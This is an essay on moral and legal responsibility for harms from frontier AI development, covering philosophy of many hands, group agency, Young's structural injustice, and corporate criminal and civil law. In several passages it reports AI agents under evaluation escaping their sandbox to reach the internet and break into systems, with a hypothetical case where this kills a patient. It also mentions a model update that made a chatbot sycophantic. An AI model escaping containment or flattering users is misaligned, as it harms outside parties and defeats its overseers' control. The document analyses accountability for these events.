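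Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers have reputations to defend. The two sides may also be applying different standards. OpenAI cites its written policies, while Korbak and colleagues cite the working norms of the time. If staff had shared slightly more with outsiders each week that summer and nothing bad had happened, the norms could have moved away from the policies without anyone noticing. That would be normalization of deviance among the safety researchers themselves. It would not explain Wang's case, which by her account was an accident.

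No one disputes that OpenAI chose to dismiss the three, but it may not have chosen the effect on the people who stayed. Korbak and colleagues say that people still at OpenAI have become afraid to speak and work as they used to, because conduct that was normal a month earlier now seems to be grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to frighten people, expected some fear and accepted it, or given it no thought. The evidence for this fear comes from three people who no longer work there, though they probably still talk to people who do.

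Even a modest amount of fear could prevent many warnings. Suppose two people notice a problem and each has a 30% chance of pressing the point with a manager. At least one of them will do so 51% of the time. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, that falls to 19%. With eight people it falls from 94% to 57%, a proportionally smaller drop, so fear most affects warnings that only a few people can give.

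The researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm its support for open disagreement and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would suggest that any fear was unintended. If the company leaves the rules vague after hearing the complaint, it will have accepted that fear, even if it did not intend it at first. OpenAI could also compare the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October 1, and check whether others who shared similar material kept their jobs.

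### Information, authority and an alternative

A practical way to decide whether someone chose an outcome is to ask whether an identifiable person had all of the following at the same time:

- *Information*: enough to see that the danger was serious, even if it was not certain. A person who suspected the danger and avoided looking counts as having it.
- *Authority*: the power to stop or delay without having to persuade anyone else.
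- *A live alternative*: another course that was open at the time and would not have been ruinous.

FAA officials seem to have had all three when they let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. So did Anthropic's leaders in February 2026, when they dropped the promise to stop even if no one else did. The OpenAI responders who handled the June 27 alert apparently lacked the warning from May. Having all three shows that a person made a decision, which may still have been a good one.

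Whoever kept GPT-4o's launch date after the protests probably also had the authority, the information and an alternative. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Lund clearly had the authority and an alternative, since he had already recommended against launching and could have held out for a warmer day. Perrow and Vaughan disagree about whether he had the information.

In a large company, the tester may have the information while a vice president has the authority, so nobody meets the test. Investigators should then apply the test to whoever arranged the work that way. An executive who set up reporting lines that kept bad results from decision-makers may have known nothing about a particular launch but still made an informed choice about the reporting lines.

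### Choosing the incentives

Both accounts can be true of the same company, because leaders can set incentives without choosing the outcome those incentives produce. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) analyze cases where harmful misconduct is profitable and deterrence is weak. They find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, even when authorities target managers personally.

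In an invented example of how this could happen, a law fines a manager $1 million for skipping a required test, and regulators catch one offender in ten, so skipping the test costs the manager $100,000 on average. The board pays a $60,000 bonus for launching on time, and the manager runs the test. The next year the board raises the bonus to $150,000, so a manager who can launch on time only by skipping the test gains $50,000 on average by doing so. Only punctuality appears in the board's minutes. After several launches without an accident, the manager may stop calculating and start to see the test as unnecessary. The decline in testing may then have been an emergent strategy, even though the bonus was a deliberate one.

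Whether the board accepted that decline is a question of evidence.

| Evidence | If the board accepted the decline | If the board did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a warning about the bonus | It kept the bonus | It changed the bonus, or nobody had warned it |
| Missing figures | Mostly bad news | Good and bad news alike |
| Preparations for trouble | Extra insurance, or legal advice about who would be liable | Nothing unusual |

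Scholz's finding suggests another way to check why managers skip the test. If they respond to the size of the fine or the bonus, they are calculating whether skipping it is worthwhile. If any fine, however small, gets them to run the test again, they had probably stopped thinking about it.

For GPT-4o, the most useful evidence would be how managers answered employees who protested about the single week of testing. Managers were trying to find out whether the schedule was safe if they asked how much more time the employees needed and whether the dry runs had covered the main dangers. But if they replied only that the date could not move, they had heard the warning and put the launch first.

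## Who is responsible when many people contributed

When some people know about a danger and others have the authority to stop a launch, an investigator may find that a dozen people contributed to a harm but no one person's decision explains it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in such different ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

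Thompson rejected two common answers. The hierarchical answer is that the person at the top is responsible for everything below. At the invented company, that would mean blaming a chief executive who may never have heard of the cuts to testing. The collective answer is that everyone in the organization is responsible together, so the accountants would be as responsible as the managers who cut the schedule. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether that person had acted freely and with adequate knowledge.

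People accused under these criteria can offer an excuse to match each one. A manager at the invented company could offer three weak ones: that anyone else in the job would have made the same cut, that nobody had mentioned the earlier cuts, or that the launch date left no choice. What another manager might have done does not change what this one did. The old schedules were on file and would have taken a few minutes to read. The launch date did not force the manager to make the cut, because the manager could have asked for a later one, even if they expected to be refused.

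Thompson's method finds individuals at fault, but only slightly. Several managers failed to look up an old schedule, and criminals shut down a hospital's network. Even added together, the personal faults seem too small for the harm. This gap makes people want to blame the company itself or look for another kind of responsibility.

### Why computing makes it harder

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. She returned to them with three coauthors a quarter of a century later. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, explain the barriers as follows:

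- *Many hands.* A company produces the software, several teams write separate parts of it, those parts rely on other people's programs, and all of it runs on hardware that can also fail.
- *Bugs.* Developers speak of errors as a natural hazard of programming, so nobody has to answer for them.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* Once people have blamed the machine, they tend to stop looking for anyone else.
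- *Ownership without liability.* Companies own their software but use license terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Machine learning makes most of these problems worse. One group gathers the data and defines the task, another chooses a type of model, others train many versions and pick the best, and another monitors the model after release. Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained, so many more people may have contributed. Developers can also say more plausibly than in 1996 that an error was unavoidable, because no statistical model is right every time.

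However, Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools improve, a bug that was once unavoidable can come to count as negligence. After an update in April 2025 made its model too flattering, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, so it would have a much weaker excuse if the same thing happened again.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) identifies a further difficulty, which is that training combines many people's contributions in a single model. When a model refuses a request, the refusal draws on its training data, people's rankings of its answers, and its developer's written principles. No single contributor could have produced it. In most institutions, several people handle an important judgment and can catch each other's mistakes, but the model makes the judgment alone. The sycophantic update fits this pattern of combined influences, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for the flattery.

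The scapegoat barrier appeared after the Hugging Face break-in, when a *Fortune* headline referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". The phrase implies that the models disobeyed, although their training had encouraged some of what they did. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a human operator for an automated system that the operator barely controlled. *The Conscience Fallacy* uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator. The staff on call on June 27 would be at risk of such blame, because their advice to let the evaluation continue is on record, while the earlier choices about training are spread over months of work by many teams.

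*No One to Blame* (2026) predicts that AI agents will lengthen the chain of contributors, as models train other models and agents start further agents. But Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through the stages as a solvable technical problem. A company could record who approved each dataset, reward signal and test. If it keeps no such record, it is partly responsible for the difficulty of identifying who contributed to a harm.

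### Blame, payment and repair

Arguments about responsibility often go nowhere because the people arguing mean different things by the word. Porter and Ryan (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and show that it has several senses. At least three matter here:

- *Blame* is a judgment about the past. It requires that a person did something wrong, or failed to do something they should have done, without a good excuse.
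- *Liability to pay* settles who bears the cost of a harm. It need not involve any fault, as when someone's property accidentally damages a neighbor's and the owner has to pay.
- *A duty about the future* is a task, such as repairing a fault or preventing the next one. A person can have it because of their job, with no part in what went wrong.

After the attack on the hospital, blame, liability and the duty to fix the problem could fall on different people. The executive who told the analyst not to bother with a chart of testing times would deserve blame. The company, or its insurer, might pay for the hospital's losses. A head of testing who joined the week after the attack would have the duty to lengthen the tests, but would clearly not deserve blame or owe the hospital money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often treat responsibility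 as only liability, and so overlook the duties that come with a role. A company that has paid a settlement can easily make this mistake and consider the matter closed, even though it still allows only six weeks for testing.

### A committee that approves what it opposes

The philosophers List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that some organizations are agents in their own right, distinct from their members. They see nothing mysterious in this, and they base part of their case on how groups vote.

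Suppose a release committee has three members. The company's rules allow it to release a model only if the testing and the safeguards are both adequate.

| | Is the testing adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Should the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

The committee withholds the model if it votes directly on release, but if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, it releases the model even though two of the three members oppose release. No member has been careless or dishonest, and each member's views are consistent.

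If the committee followed the majority on every question, it would hold that the testing is adequate, that the safeguards are adequate, that adequate testing and safeguards are enough to justify release, and that it should not release the model. To avoid contradicting itself, it has to overrule a majority of its members on at least one of these questions. List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons consistently over time needs a view of its own, which will sometimes differ from what most of its members think.

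With a third condition, such as adequate monitoring after release, the committee can even release a model that all three members wanted to hold back. This happens if Ana, Ben and Chloe each reject a different condition and accept the other two, because each condition then passes by two votes to one.

This need not be a rare accident. Go back to two conditions, and suppose that each member approves each condition with probability *p*, independently of everything else. The chance that a vote on the conditions releases a model that most members oppose is

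6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)².

This conflict is most common when *p* is two thirds, where it occurs in about 13% of all votes. At that value, the committee would approve about 55% of models, so roughly one release in four would go against the majority. Real members talk to each other and tend to agree, which would make the conflict less common.

The example shows that an organization's decision and its members' opinions are poor evidence of each other. An investigator who read only the minutes would correctly conclude that the committee had found the model safe on both counts, and one who only interviewed the members would correctly conclude that most of them had been against the release.

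This case does not show that the company had a harmful purpose, or that nobody is responsible. Ana wanted the release. Ben and Chloe heard the totals and could have asked for a direct vote before the model went out. Somebody chose the voting rule, perhaps after noticing that it approves more releases. The four grades of intent therefore have to be applied to each person separately, including whoever wrote the committee's rules.

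Many philosophers deny that a company can deserve blame. A company has no conscience and feels no guilt, and punishing it means punishing shareholders and staff, most of whom had nothing to do with the harm. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that it is a mistake to think of corporations as moral agents or treat them as such, and that this mistake is why corporate social responsibility has achieved so little. The article recommends making control of companies a political goal instead of appealing to their morals.

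Braham and van Hees (2009) make a different objection in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They argue that philosophers are too quick to conclude, as Pettit did in 2007, that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. They call this the problem of no hands and attribute it mostly to the methods philosophers use to assign responsibility to individuals. The release committee example supports them, since asking a few more questions revealed several people who could have prevented the outcome.

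It can also make sense to hold the company responsible. Only the company can pay for a large harm, and it will still have the voting rule after Ana, Ben and Chloe have left. These reasons support liability and duties about the future, whether or not a company can feel guilt. Blaming the company is harder to justify, and if it takes all the blame, the person who chose the voting rule gets none.

### Young's social connection model

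Group agency applies to organizations that have some way of making decisions, which an industry or a market lacks. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible for harms that arise in industries and markets, using the clothing trade as her main example. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) describes garment workers, some as young as 13, who work shifts of 10 to 16 hours in hot, badly ventilated factories. The factory owner says that competitors would undercut any decent employer. The exporter who placed the order is under pressure from a famous brand, and the shopper who buys the shirt has never heard of the factory. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

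Young called this structural injustice. It exists when people pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules collectively put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while others benefit. She thought that blame and liability still applied to bosses who beat workers or broke labor law, but that this approach, which she called the liability model, missed nearly everyone else who contributed. Her social connection model holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. It has five features.

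| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular people, which implies that others are not | Everyone who contributes, even if some are also guilty of crimes |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal conditions | The normal conditions themselves |
| Direction | Mostly toward the past | Mostly toward the future |
| How people hold it | Each answers for a separate act | All share it, and nobody can measure their own part |
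| How people meet it | They pay or accept punishment | They join others to change the process |

Someone applying Young's model, like someone using the structural analysis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, would look beyond the managers who cut the tests to the launch dates they had to meet.

Young thought that what people owe differs from person to person. In *Responsibility for Justice*, she gave four guides to what a person should do: how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it (privilege), how much interest they have in changing it, and how well they can act together with others (collective ability). *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013) summarizes these guides. Young did not apply them to AI companies, but they can be applied there fairly easily.

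An engineer at a frontier AI company has little power over launch dates, but can refuse to sign off on a test that was too short. Engineers gain from the race through high pay and often through shares. Their interest in safety is probably about the same as anyone else's, apart from the discomfort of having helped to build the technology. Their main strength is that they can act together, because they know one another and are hard to replace. The letter on pacing the frontier showed how quickly they can organize. Young asks people to act with others, so an engineer who complains alone has done less than she asks.

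The chief executive has far more power than anyone else on this list and gains the most. They can reschedule a launch, change what managers earn bonuses for, and call rivals or ministers, although the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down makes calling rivals riskier. They have an interest in both caution and speed, since either a disaster or falling behind could ruin the company. The chief executive has a great deal of responsibility according to Young's guides, including a responsibility to publicly support limits that would bind the company too.

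An investor's responsibility depends largely on the size of their holding. A fund with a tenth of the shares can question directors and vote against them. Someone with a few shares in a pension gains little and can do little except support other shareholders who ask for the testing record. Both have reason to avoid a disaster that would wipe out their money, but an investor who plans to sell next month has much less reason to.

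A business customer can ask for test results before it signs a contract, and can buy elsewhere if the company refuses. It gains from cheap and capable models, but it may also have the strongest interest of the four, because a dangerous model could attack its own network. Young argued similarly that garment workers, though victims, can share the responsibility to change the process that harms them, because they have the most to gain and know the most about it. The hospital in the invented case did nothing wrong, and its silence is not a fault under Young's model, but hospitals that buy AI models could together demand longer tests.

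### What liability can reach

Barry and Ferracioli think that Young gave up on liability too soon. She assumed that people are liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been less bad, without them. A single shopper's purchase fails that test, but lawyers and legal theorists widely reject the test. In Barry and Ferracioli's example, Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the two fires merge. Both are liable, even though neither made a difference to the outcome.

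The managers who cut testing are in much the same position as Alice and Helen. Suppose that a simulated attack on a large network would have exposed the fifth model's dangerous ability, but that this exercise requires a testing schedule of at least nine weeks. Four managers cut the schedule from twelve weeks to six, by two weeks, one week, two weeks and one week. If any one of them had refused and the others had made the same cuts, the schedule would have been seven or eight weeks, still too short for the exercise. By Young's test, none of the four caused the company to drop it.

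Legal theorists have another test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. Here, cuts totaling four weeks are enough to leave no time for the exercise. Each manager's cut is a necessary part of some combination that totals four weeks, either two cuts of two weeks or one of two weeks and two of one week, so by this test all four managers contributed.

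That rebuts the excuse "it would have happened anyway", but it does not establish blame, which also depends on what each manager knew or should have found out. The social connection model is still needed, because the same test might count millions of shoppers as causes of sweatshops, and no court could sensibly hear cases against them all.

### Nussbaum's objection

Young died in 2006, before finishing *Responsibility for Justice*. According to Risse's review, the book appeared in 2011 with a foreword in which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to its central idea. Young had written that we may criticize people who do nothing to change an unjust process, but should not blame them. Nussbaum argued that if people ought to help change the process and don't, they are guilty of having failed once the time for acting has passed. She thought Young's view lets people off exactly when they have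 neglected their duty.

Suppose an AI company's board learns in January that the company's bonuses encourage managers to cut tests. The board has a duty to act, but it does nothing all year. On a purely forward-looking view of responsibility, the board has the same duty the next January and is not blamed for the year of inaction, so it could go on delaying indefinitely.

A defender of Young can answer that responsibility for an unjust process, in her sense, always concerns what a person can do from now on. A claim about it can therefore be true at one time and false later without contradiction, just as "tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday. This makes the model consistent but hard to use. People act partly because they expect to feel ashamed if they don't, and someone who hears "we are criticizing you, not blaming you" is unlikely to notice the difference.

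Later critics mostly side with Nussbaum. Rastogi (2025), in a thesis about two fictional people with different positions in a sweatshop system, argues that Young was wrong to separate political from moral responsibility, because people who fail in their political responsibility can deserve moral blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* credits Young's model with directing Americans toward dismantling the institutions that contribute to unjust wars, but objects that it plays down the guilt of an electorate that voted in 2004 to continue the war in Iraq.

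Young's practical reason for avoiding blame was that accused people become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded at least partly because it blamed Nike and other large companies by name. They argue that shoppers who saw Nike accused felt involved rather than absolved, because they were wearing its shoes. Neither side measured the effect of blame, and it may well differ between a shopper reading a leaflet and an executive advised by lawyers.

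The two views can be combined if blame starts when a duty has gone unmet for long enough. For now, the most powerful signers of the letter on pacing the frontier have a duty to help make a slowdown possible, but they are not yet to blame. If a signer who runs a company has done nothing to help by the summer of 2027, Nussbaum's objection will apply, and the letter's date will show when the duty began.

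### Few companies with known leaders

Several philosophers and computer scientists have applied the idea of structural injustice to AI. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) considers algorithms that inform decisions such as how courts treat defendants. An algorithm may be fair at its own step and still do harm, because other institutions connect a risk score to prison, and prison to the decline of a neighborhood. The whole chain can be unjust even if no one in it is to blame. The paper assumes that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for these consequences, but Young thought this needed an argument.

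*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses an example closer to the frontier AI companies. A benchmark is a standard set of scored problems used to rank AI models. Researchers who chase a high score do nothing wrong, and most of them want to improve the field. But the rewards increasingly go to companies that can afford to compete, while work that the popular benchmarks don't measure, such as research on less widely used languages, gets little attention.

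Sometimes identifiable people make a less innocent choice. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. Identifiable people at OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

Branford and Kraft use three categories of structural injustice from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. In a *pure* structural injustice, nobody intends the harm or has the power to end it. In an *avoidable* one, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to. In a *deliberate* one, they keep the structure in place for their own gain. McKeown holds that powerful agents in the last two cases bear moral as well as political responsibility. Branford and Kraft judge benchmarking to be an avoidable injustice, because nobody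 set it up to do harm but the leading companies could now change it.

The race between frontier AI companies also looks avoidable, at least in part. Young's comparison with sweatshops is weaker here because there are only a handful of these companies and their leaders are publicly known. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some of their training, while a factory owner close to bankruptcy had no such freedom. If a company's leaders called for limits in public and lobbied against them in private, the injustice would become deliberate. McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice too, because large clothing companies threatened to leave countries that raised wages, so more people may be to blame for sweatshops than Young allowed.

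Not every harm from AI is a structural injustice. Young's examples of harms that suit the liability model were a robbery and an oil spill, which are over by the time anyone assigns blame. The Hugging Face break-in also suits that model, because it began and ended on known dates, one company ran the agents, and an investigator can ask who restarted the evaluations on July 7. Young's own model would be a poor substitute for that investigation.

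The comparison to clothing shoppers fits people outside the AI companies better than people inside them. Businesses that buy the newest model and savers whose pension funds hold the shares are as numerous as clothing shoppers, and they know about as little of what happens inside the companies as shoppers know of the factories. Each of them adds a little to the pressure for faster releases. It would be silly to blame them for a particular break-in, but they do contribute to the pressure that a chief executive cites as a reason not to slow down.

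## Law that does not depend on intent

Young's model can spread responsibility over millions of people, but a court has to decide whether one defendant committed an offense or owes somebody money. For serious crimes, prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. That is hard when the facts that would have alarmed anyone who knew them all are divided among employees who never shared them with each other.

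Suppose a company called Cedar tests AI agents on a network that should have no connection to the internet. On March 3, its infrastructure team finds that an agent has reached the internet through a software server, and records this in its own log. On March 17, its evaluation team approves more testing, in which hundreds of agents will practice breaking into computers. The evaluation team has never seen the log, and the infrastructure team doesn't know what the agents are about to practice. The agents escape through the same server and disable an ambulance dispatch system for six hours, and a patient dies waiting. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when one team saw agents reach the internet in late May and on-call responders let an evaluation continue a month later.

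Nobody at Cedar consciously disregarded a serious risk, so nobody was reckless in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense. American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909. Prosecutors must still show that an employee committed the crime. English courts long required the guilty person to be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that operated the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. But when prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, the judge directed the jury to acquit it in 1990, because there was not enough evidence to convict any of its senior managers personally.

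Intent is also harder to establish when a program plays a part in the harm. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the Florida State University shooting. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find the guilty mind in the company or its staff.

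### Adding up what employees know

American prosecutors found one way around the problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report such withdrawals, but it did not. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, which was fined $1.24 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

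Under this theory, a prosecutor only has to prove that employees learned the separate facts in the course of their work. Cedar's infrastructure team knew about the way out and its evaluators knew about the attack, so the theory treats Cedar as having known that agents practicing break-ins had a way out. Cedar can answer that combining these facts does not amount to deciding to run the risk.

Later courts have mostly accepted that answer. In *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990), a federal judge was willing to combine employees' knowledge but not their intent. In 2010, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a fraud verdict against the contractor SAIC because the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew. Even the Bank of New England's conviction is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the court also cited evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent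 to the reporting rules.

### Culture and management as fault

Section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness from its culture. The prosecutor can do this by showing that the culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey it. Culture includes practices as well as written policies, and the culture of one department can be enough. Cedar would be in trouble if its teams routinely kept security findings to themselves because reporting one would halt everybody's tests. It could defend itself by showing that staff normally reported such findings and that managers acted when someone didn't.

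The next section of the Code fits Cedar even better. For offenses of negligence, a court can combine the conduct of any number of employees, even if none of them was negligent alone. The Code lists a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying relevant information to the relevant people as one kind of evidence of negligence. These provisions have applied to federal offenses generally since 2001, but prosecutors have seldom relied on them, partly because Parliament excluded them from major business statutes, so it is unclear how much evidence of a bad culture would persuade a jury.

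A company can be convicted under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 without proof of a state of mind. A prosecutor must prove that the way the company organized its activities caused a death and grossly breached a duty of care owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the company's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect. The way senior managers ran the activities must also have been a substantial part of the breach. If the patient had died in Britain, prosecutors could argue that Cedar's senior managers ran dangerous tests without giving staff any way to share warnings. Cedar would reply that it owed no duty to a stranger in another organization's care, or that the failure was confined to one team's log.

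The first company convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical, a small engineering firm fined £385,000 in 2011 after a pit collapsed on a young geologist. Most of the companies convicted since then have also been small. The senior-management requirement probably helps explain this, because the head of a small firm may personally decide how to dig a pit, while the head of a large one may never hear of it. Parliament meant the Act for companies like the ferry operator, but prosecutors have mainly used it to convict firms they might have convicted under the old law.

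### Offenses of failing to prevent

Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecutor has to prove the bribe but doesn't have to prove that anyone in charge knew of it. The company has a defense if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament has since created similar offenses for tax evasion and, from September 2025, for fraud that benefits large organizations.

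Large companies have usually settled. In 2017, Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million in a case that included failure to prevent bribery, and prosecutors suspended the charges. Juries have rarely considered the defense, but one rejected it in 2018 when Skansen Interiors, a firm with about 30 employees, argued that a business of its size needed only simple procedures.

None of these offenses would apply to Cedar, because each requires a person to have committed an underlying crime and AI agents are not people. A legislature could make it an offense for a company to fail to prevent its AI system from breaking into other people's computers. Cedar would then have to prove that its procedures were reasonable, which would be difficult because the evaluators never saw the log.

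### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence suit, the injured party must prove that the company owed them a duty, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Scattered knowledge is a poor defense here, because a court can ask what a careful company would have found out. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose an escape would do $50 million of damage, and a log shared by all of Cedar's teams would cut the chance of an escape from 2% to 1% at a cost of $100,000 per round of testing. The log would prevent $500,000 of expected harm per round, so leaving it out is careless. Cedar could still argue that its carelessness did not cause the death, because the evaluators would have gone ahead even if they had read the log.

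Under strict liability, the injured party doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the activity was abnormally dangerous, as blasting with explosives is, and that it caused the harm. Courts have kept this category small and might well exclude software testing. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 why the choice between negligence and strict liability matters even for careful companies. Suppose each round of testing is worth $300,000 to Cedar, and that even with the shared log there is a 1% chance of an escape, or $500,000 of expected harm. Under negligence law Cedar bears none of this harm, so it runs the test and gains $200,000 after paying for the log. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $300,000, so it doesn't run the test.

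Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The suit's ten counts include both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit also names Altman, and intent matters in the case against him because the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct.

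In a few fields, American criminal law can hold an executive responsible for a violation he neither intended nor knew about. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975) that the president of a supermarket chain could be guilty of a food-safety offense because rats had infested one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, and he could have raised the defense that he was powerless to do so. He was fined $250. A similar rule for AI would put Cedar's chief executive at risk of prosecution even if no one outside the infrastructure team had known about the log.

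### What directors have to watch

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has allowed such claims since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Shareholders must prove either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or that they had a system and consciously ignored warnings from it. Shareholders must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The claim therefore depends on a state of mind, but the directors need not have wanted or foreseen the harm. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they made an honest attempt at oversight, even a poor one.

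For two decades, judges dismissed most of these suits early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court inferred from the minutes that the board had not discussed the subject. The case settled for $60 million.

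A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders used internal documents to argue that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and that managers raised it only when they chose to. They also alleged that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem, so the judge let them pursue both kinds of claim. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. The money went to Boeing because the suit was brought on its behalf, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

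Cedar's directors would probably win such a case if they had a safety committee that met regularly, because the warning never reached them. Its executives might be at greater risk, since a Delaware court held in 2023 that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of security who knew that teams kept findings to themselves and deliberately did nothing could be liable.

### The states and OpenAI

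State attorneys general have relied mostly on consumer protection laws. On August 3, 2026, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could run them safely. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the demand to stop testing covered only evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking.

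Alabama went further on August 24 with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) described the question as whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke the law, so the investigation covers two very different states of mind. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including requests for the names of everyone involved in the testing and all material on how OpenAI became aware of the intrusion. At Cedar, those requests would let one reader see both the log and the approval for the first time.

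Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena. When the state approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it gave the company a year to ensure that at least two directors of the controlling nonprofit, including the chair of the safety committee, were not on the board of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must warn the attorney general of significant changes in governance. It would be hard to argue that a board with a safety committee has no oversight system, so a *Caremark* suit would probably have to show that directors ignored warnings they received.

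California is the only state known to have sued OpenAI over the break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed suit in San Francisco on November 16. Bonta summarized the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

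The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a company can violate it with statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed them. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. OpenAI can argue that its safety statements were accurate, or that an attack on one company did not interfere with the public's rights.

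Neither claim always requires proof of intent, yet the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. It also blames an internal culture that put growth first, and alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape. The Attorney General has practical reasons to plead knowledge even where he may not need it. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for the nuisance of lead paint in homes, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Willfulness can also raise the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, up to a maximum of $2,500 per violation.

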